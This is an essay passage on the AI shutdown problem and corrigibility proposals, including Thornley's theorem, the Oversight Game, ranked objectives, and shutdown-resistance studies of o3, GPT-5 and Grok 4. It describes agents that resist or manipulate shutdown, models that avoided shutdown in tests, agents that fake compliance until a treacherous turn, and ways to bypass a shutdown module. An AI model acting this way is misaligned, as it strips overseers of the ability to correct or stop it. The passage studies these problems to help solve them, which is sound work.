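The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that this difficulty affects far more than one method. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's first theorem and its assumptions.

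Suppose that the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower this to 10% or raise it to 90%. If running is worth 10 to it and being off is worth 4, its expected values are:

- leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7;
- preventing the press: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4;
- causing the press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

An agent that values running more than being off will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, while one that values being off more will cause the press. According to the theorem, an agent with any preference between the two outcomes will reliably manipulate whether the button is pressed.

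Thornley's assumptions are weaker than those behind this arithmetic, because the agent need not assign numbers to outcomes. Its preferences must be transitive, and its preference between two options must not depend on which others are available. It must prefer a higher chance of an outcome it prefers, and must not mind shifts in probability between outcomes it is indifferent between. It must plan by working backwards from what it expects to do later. Finally, it must care about tampering with the button only for the results.

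Thornley also showed that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button.

An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore either violate one of these assumptions or have no preference between running and being off. Indifference is too fragile, as we saw in the example of the button's spare parts, so Thornley proposes incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job in Lisbon and one in Oslo. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra €10 a month in Lisbon would settle it. It probably won't, because she has no preference between the two jobs, and slightly improving one of them doesn't create a preference. If an agent had the same attitude to running for a long or a short time, a small gain would not make it prefer either.

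Thornley proposes that the agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. It would rather collect five coins than four if it shuts down at noon, and nine rather than eight if it shuts down at midnight, but it has no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight. Thornley argues that such an agent won't give up anything to change its chances of surviving longer, and that resisting shutdown in the real world nearly always means sacrificing something.

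He and Carissa Cullen led a group that has trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. One measure of success is neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible length:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability of a game of length l. With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the longer game scores 0 and one that chooses each half the time scores 1. The other measure is usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a game of whatever length it has. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

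Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still achieve much less than people want. Suppose the longer game offers 100 coins and the shorter one offers 1. A neutral agent collects about 50 on average and still gets a perfect score for usefulness, while an ordinary agent always plays the longer game and collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. He calls this a high "safety tax" and thinks makers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting it. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs also has no obvious reason to repair its shutdown button, so the proposal meets only part of what Soares and his co-authors asked for.

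### Being told to stop

Thorstad also doubts that the theorem describes the cases people worry about. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to, because the command changes its preference. Thornley's theorem covers an agent deciding about a button before anybody has asked it to stop. If people ask first, the agent may conclude that continuing would be dangerous. It may also care about respecting the request, in which case it is no longer indifferent to tampering with the button.

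As the intelligence gap grows, an agent that stops only because it treats the request as a warning becomes less likely to comply. As in the off-switch game, it will ignore warnings from people whose judgement it has good reason to distrust. An agent that respects requests for their own sake would stop even if it were sure that the people making them were mistaken. Overseers need this second kind of agent, but its makers must first instil that respect for requests. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike button manipulation. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically asked it not to. He thinks this is a much stronger claim than saying that agents won't always do what we want.

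### Ranking the objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposes giving an agent separate objectives in a strict order of priority. These are, from highest to lowest, deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. The agent may not give up any amount of a higher objective for any amount of a lower one. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), Overman and Bayati note that this design provably meets criteria for corrigibility without making the agent uncertain about people's preferences.

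So the agent should keep deferring even after it has learned everything about its overseer. No gain for its task, whether a few reused parts or a cure for cancer, would justify disabling the switch.

The proof assumes that the agent has these objectives, or close approximations of them, and that each one measures what its name suggests. A strict order also makes errors near the top more serious. If "low impact" is a matter of degree, some action will nearly always have slightly less impact than the useful one, and the agent may never do its task. Asimov's first law had the same defect. If makers have the agent ignore small differences, they must choose a threshold, and a capable agent might do a lot of damage in steps that each fall below it.

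Deference works better as the top priority because an agent can often satisfy it completely by stopping when told to. But deference also requires not manipulating people, and manipulation is hard to define. When an agent explains the benefits of its plan very well, it may be informing its overseer or manipulating her, and no simple measure distinguishes the two.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game from one decision to many. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action, and a layer added on top either carries it out or asks the human. At the same time, the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. She can change the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asked and she chose to oversee.

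They prove a "local alignment theorem", which says that if the agent benefits by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human does not lose by it. The theorem depends on two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that each side's expected total reward splits into two parts:

- agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the human's choices;
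- human's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's choices.

The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's separate part doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking, so she gets no benefit from the asking itself.

To prove this, suppose the agent gains 3 by playing. The separate part of its value depends only on her choices, which haven't changed, so the shared part must have risen by 3. Her value includes the same shared part, and by the second condition her separate part hasn't fallen, so she gains at least 3 too.

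The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati's reward heavily penalises unsafe actions and lightly penalises each question and each act of oversight. In one test, a program had learned an efficient path across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in three places along the path. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so when she intervened she chose a safe move at random. After training, the agent asked and the human oversaw it near the lava, and the violations stopped.

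The researchers also tried 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock. On average, the trained agent asked 99.4% of the time when a step was risky and 3.9% of the time when it was safe. But a language model played the human, and the researchers had labelled the risky steps in advance.

The theorem is sound, but its first condition assumes much of what the overseer wants to know. An agent whose aims really conflict with hers will not usually share a potential with her. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. This is reasonable for the added layer, since the designer chooses its rewards, but it is less reassuring if the underlying agent can influence the layer or if training has given the layer an aim other than its reward.

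They also prove a version of the result for rewards that match only approximately. If each side's reward at every step is within κ of a common one, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by playing, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40. Stepping in lava carried a penalty of 50 in their experiment, so even a small mismatch can leave a weak guarantee over a long task.

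The guarantee is most useful in its intended setting, where cooperative agents make more decisions than people can check. In the grid world, the human knew less than the agent about reaching the goal but was still useful because she could recognise danger. An overseer who couldn't recognise danger could not reliably define the penalty for unsafe actions.

### Checking a willingness to defer

Whichever design they choose, the makers have to find out whether the trained agent has the disposition they wanted. They can start by giving it chances to resist. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers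 told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when their instructions also explained how to allow it. This suggests the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than having a settled wish to survive. Such tests are useful for systems that have little ability or reason to fool the testers. But an agent that wanted to avoid correction and recognised the test would comply and score the same as a corrigible one.

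Testers also have to infer what an agent will do in situations they can't stage. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modelled this by assuming that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward that fits its training, so training puts no limit on its behaviour in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake just because she has never seen one before, and language models generalise in a similar way. That is a good reply for most new situations, but the first time the agent could refuse correction and get away with it differs from all the tests in a way that matters. A treacherous turn would come then, and the makers can't safely stage that situation in a test.

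The makers might therefore try to verify something smaller, such as Carey's hard-coded shutdown module. People could check its code line by line, and the theorems that rule out a universal test for harm don't rule out a proof about one short program. But in Carey's own example, a faulty robot can bypass a module that works perfectly. The makers would also have to prove that the agent can't bypass the module, which depends on everything the agent can reach.

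The agent's makers could also check the disposition early, while people can still out-think the agent, and then increase its abilities gradually. Paul Christiano has argued that a corrigible agent would help with this, because it would want its makers to find and repair flaws in its corrigibility. Small flaws would then shrink over time. Yudkowsky is much more doubtful. He thinks deference conflicts with competent goal pursuit, so an agent will tend to become less deferential as it gets better at pursuing goals.

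Which of them is right may depend on why the agent defers. If it defers because it has a lot to learn from its overseer, it could pass every early test honestly and still stop deferring later, without any change in its aims. An agent that puts obedience above its task would keep deferring as it learned more. But its makers would need to know that it had learned to value obedience, and not something that looked the same for as long as they could check.
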